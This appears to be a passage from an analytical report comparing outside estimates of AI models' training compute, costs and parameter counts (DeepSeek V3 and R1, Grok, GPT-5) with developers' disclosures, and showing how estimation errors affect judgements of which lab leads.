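The speed was probably low because V3's experts are on different chips, which must constantly send each other data. Each token requires several transfers, and Epoch AI calculated that one of these, across all tokens, would take 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks, in a run of about 55 days. DeepSeek limited the delay by running transfers and arithmetic at the same time and by placing experts that are often used together near each other.

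*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar check with its own formulas and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below the reported total. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mostly because it implies a rent of less than $1.20 per chip-hour. Comparing only the dollar figures would therefore make its estimate of training compute look much less accurate than it was.

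These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. If DeepSeek had reported half its actual token count and half its actual chip-hours, the two figures would have been just as consistent in Epoch AI's calculation.

### R1: a good answer from bad inputs

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 left out the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek omitted it deliberately, because the real figure would reveal that the company had more chips than it admitted. Epoch AI used the training procedure to estimate the cost. Its central estimate was about $1 million, which it thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

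In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature* that disclosed the cost of R1's additional training. It took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI's estimate was 3.4 times that amount. The $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. SemiAnalysis had wrongly taken DeepSeek's earlier silence about the figure as a sign that it was very large.

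The new paper also gave details that show where Epoch AI's calculation went wrong. Its largest component was the training of R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error and whose outputs helped train R1. The amount of arithmetic this takes is roughly

training steps × answers per step × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

The factor is 8 rather than 6 because V3's form of attention adds to the computation needed to generate long answers. Epoch AI read the number of steps and the length of the answers from DeepSeek's graphs, but it had to take the number of answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per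 step.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost | about $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many answers but overestimated the cost of this stage only fivefold, so a second error must have offset most of the first. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips would run at about the same percentage of their peak speed as in pre-training, and called 5% unrealistically low. With 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 1% of peak, or only 3 or 4% if the answers were three times as long on average.

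Epoch AI's estimate in dollars was reasonably accurate because its errors offset each other, but its estimate of the number of operations used to train R1-Zero was perhaps 30 to 100 times too high. An outsider who used that figure to study training efficiency would have thought that teaching a model to reason took far more computation than it did.

DeepSeek's disclosure has limits too. The cost breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper, includes $10,000 for creating training data but omits the cost of preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Peer reviewers also can't inspect a data centre to check which chips it holds. US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorization, and Nvidia confirmed only that the H800s had arrived before export restrictions took effect. The claim of 50,000 chips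 has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

### The comparisons so far

Only one of the cases in the table produced a perfect result. Carlini and colleagues recovered the network widths of five OpenAI models from the company's API, and OpenAI confirmed the widths in 2024.

| Quantity | Method | Outside estimate | Developer's figure | Error | Estimate came first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of OpenAI's ada and babbage | Rank of API outputs | 1,024 and 2,048 | Same | None | Yes |
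| Grok 2, total parameters | Consultant's judgement | 600 billion | 270 billion | 2.2× too high | Yes |
| R1, added training cost | Calculation from training procedure | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4× too high | Yes |
| V3, chip-hours | Formulas applied to published design | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 1.1× too low | No |
| Grok 3, total parameters | Factual recall | 2.1 trillion | 3 trillion (Musk) | 1.4× too low | No |
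| Grok 4, total parameters | Factual recall | 2.0 trillion | 3 trillion (Musk) | 1.5× too low | No |
| Grok 4.20, total parameters | Factual recall | 689 billion | 500 billion (second-hand) | 1.4× too high | Unclear |

Apart from the width estimates, only those for Grok 2 and R1 clearly came before the figures they were checked against. These two also had the largest errors. Both were too high, which would make the developers look less efficient than they were, but two cases are too few to establish a general bias.

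The table omits the most widely repeated estimates, the leaked figures for GPT-4 and Erdil's parameter counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because nobody has been able to check them. The developers that do release figures may also be unusual. xAI released Grok 2's weights once it had a newer model to sell, and DeepSeek routinely publishes its methods. Labs that guard their methods more closely may be harder to estimate, in which case the errors in the table are smaller than is typical.

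### A forecast that nobody can score

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. Models had shrunk since GPT-4, but he thought some of the causes would not recur. Developers had already switched to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training tokens, and demand was unlikely to jump again as it had after ChatGPT. He also expected better chips to make larger models affordable to run.

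Scoring the forecast requires the sizes of GPT-4 and the newer models, and a list of the models that count. Erdil used the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. Among the leading American closed models released in 2025, only Grok 3 and Grok 4 have a size given by their developer, and that figure, 3 trillion, would put both above GPT-4.

Li's recall test estimates the missing sizes at 3.0 trillion parameters for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 trillion for Grok 3, 2.0 trillion for GPT-5 and 847 billion for Claude Opus 4.1. Three of the four estimates exceed 1.8 trillion, but all four 90% ranges include that figure. Of Erdil's two examples, GPT-5 is above it and Claude is below, though Claude's frequent refusals may explain its low estimate.

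Li's test can also supply the baseline. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which the formula converts to about 620 billion parameters, and the estimates for all four newer models are higher. Using one method for every model is fairer than comparing a recall estimate with a leaked figure, so this is some evidence that Erdil was right about closed models. Including open-weight models would weaken the case, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion.

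The forecast therefore seems more likely right than wrong, but it can't be resolved. To make such a forecast scorable, a forecaster would have to name the models in advance and say what to do if their developers never disclosed a size. Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that generation appeared, a period that runs into 2028. The clearest evidence so far is Musk's claim, reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, that Grok 5 would be double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4.

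### Why tests on open-weight models may mislead

Because labs disclose so little, researchers mostly test their methods on open-weight models. Li's method did well on these, with a typical error of about a factor of 1.5. Closed models differ from them in several ways, so it is doubtful that the method would be as accurate on closed models.

The leading closed models are probably larger than most of the models Li used for calibration. Only two of the 93 calibration models have more than a trillion parameters, but 17 of the 33 closed models in the main results table have central estimates of a trillion or more. About half of the estimates in the table are therefore at or beyond the edge of the range on which Li tested the method.

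Li also left some open-weight models out of the calibration because they refused to answer unusually often or because post-training had damaged their recall. That is reasonable when the true size is known and the model is clearly an outlier. With a closed model, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from few parameters or many refusals, so outsiders can't exclude the models with these problems. The error of 1.5 therefore describes models without them. Anthropic's models refuse most often, but their parameter counts are undisclosed, so outsiders can't check how large the error becomes.

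An open-weight model also tends to behave predictably when a researcher runs it on known chips, whereas a closed one reaches the researcher through a company's serving system, which may alter its outputs. Li cites a study that tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced outputs measurably different from those of Meta's own weights. Customers of a closed model have no original weights to make such a comparison with. Its price can also change overnight without any change to the model, as the o3 price cut showed.

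Finally, the developer of a closed model may not want outsiders to estimate its size. OpenAI and Google have restricted their APIs to block the width method, which is the most accurate. The other methods would also be easy to defeat, since a company could slow its answers slightly, train its model to decline questions about obscure facts, or send some requests to a smaller model. There is no public evidence that any lab has done these things to hide a model's size, but labs do all of them for commercial reasons, and the effect on the estimates is the same.

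### Models that outsiders can't reach

Any estimate based on a product reflects a model that the lab finished some time ago, and the lab may already be using a better one. Epoch AI notes that leading labs could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

Evidence about the length of the delay is sparse. When Epoch AI compares companies' research spending with the models it produced, it matches each period of spending to models released one quarter later, on the grounds that labs spend the money several months before release. That is an assumption, though a few individual cases support delays of about this length:

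- OpenAI spent about six months on post-training before it released GPT-4.
- xAI trained Grok-1 in October 2023 and offered it to users that December.
- DeepSeek's training text for V3 ends in July 2024 and pre-training took less than two months. If training began soon after July, at most about three months passed between the end of pre-training and V3's release in December.

Labs can keep new methods internal for longer than they do individual models. Reuters reported on OpenAI's Q* project about ten months before o1 came out. Labs may also withhold some models indefinitely, such as those that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly considered too dangerous to release.

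A delay affects an estimate of a lead only if it differs between the two labs:

true lead = lead between released models + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose an open-weight model comes out three months after the best closed model and matches it. If the leader had held its finished model for six months before release and the follower had held its own for two, the true lead was seven months. If both had waited four months, the lead was three. xAI and DeepSeek, which were trying to catch up, waited less time than OpenAI did, which suggests that comparisons between released models understate the leader's advantage. But these examples are old, and competition may since have changed how long labs wait.

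### What the uncertainty does to a lead

The errors in these estimates carry over into any estimate of how far one lab or country is ahead. In effective compute, the lead is a product:

lead = compute ratio × efficiency ratio

The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and the efficiency ratio compares their methods and data in the same way. Suppose the leader has four times the compute, and outsiders can say only that its efficiency is between 0.3 and 3 times the follower's. The lead is then between 1.2-fold and 12-fold.

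The upper figure for efficiency is not extreme. In January 2025, Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. At Ho's two rates of improvement, a six-month lag is a 1.7- to 3.2-fold difference in efficiency.

To turn the lead into time, one also needs the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier, g:

lead in months = 12 × ln(lead) ÷ ln(g)

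If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their product, g, is 15. A 1.2-fold lead then equals less than a month of progress, and a 12-fold lead equals 11 months. The growth rate is also uncertain. If compute grows threefold and efficiency doubles, g is only 6. Patel and colleagues cite efficiency gains as high as tenfold a year, which would make g 40 if compute grew fourfold.

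| Leader's relative efficiency | Lead in effective compute | Months at g = 6 | Months at g = 15 | Months at g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2× | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 4× | 9.3 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 12× | 16.6 | 11.0 | 8.1 |

All of these inputs are illustrative, but in the table the efficiency ratio matters more than the growth rate, g. At g = 15, moving from the lowest efficiency to the highest adds about 10 months, while raising g from 6 to 40 at equal efficiency removes less than 5 months.

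The follower would need to be more than four times as efficient as the leader to cancel the leader's compute advantage, which is slightly beyond the assumed range. But the fourfold compute ratio is also an estimate. If it could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the lead could range from a factor of 0.6, which would put the supposed leader about two months behind, to a factor of 24, which would put it 14 months ahead. Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. Treating the two ranges as independent 90% ranges gives a lead of between zero and about 12 months.

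An unreleased model can matter as much as a secret method in this calculation. At g = 15, effective compute doubles in about three months, so a leader that holds back a model three months longer than its rival has an extra advantage equivalent to a twofold efficiency gain. Outsiders could not detect this advantage from its products.

### When agreement between estimates means something

A second method can narrow the range if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that two methods each give the same efficiency range, 0.3 to 3. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale multiplies the margin by

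√((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the margin shrinks by about 30%. With fourfold compute and g = 15, the lead is then between 2.3 and 9.5 months instead of 0.8 and 11. If ρ is 0.8, the range is 1.1 to 10.7 months, hardly better than one method alone. Adding more methods with the same flaw would not help much either.

Methods that look different can share errors. A company may store its model's parameters in fewer bits to save money. The model then generates text faster, so an outsider who estimates its size from its speed will guess too low. If the model also loses some obscure facts, an estimate based on factual recall will be too low as well, and the two estimates would agree even though both are wrong.

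Estimates more often agree because they rely on the same source. Erdil's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, both depend on the GPT-4 leak. Musk's figure for Grok 3 and Li's estimate rest on unrelated evidence, since Musk spoke as an executive and Li tested the model's answers. Their rough agreement is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy, even though Li could have known what Musk had said.

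An error shared by two labs' estimates does less harm when the labs are compared, because it can cancel. If GPT-4 was half its leaked size, Erdil's figures for GPT-4o and Sonnet would both fall by half, and Sonnet would still look twice as large. A lead is also a ratio, so it doesn't change if an assumption is equally wrong for both labs. Errors that affect one lab more than the other are more serious. Refusals lower the estimates for Anthropic's models far more than those for OpenAI's, so a recall test can get the comparison between them wrong even if its estimates are accurate on average.
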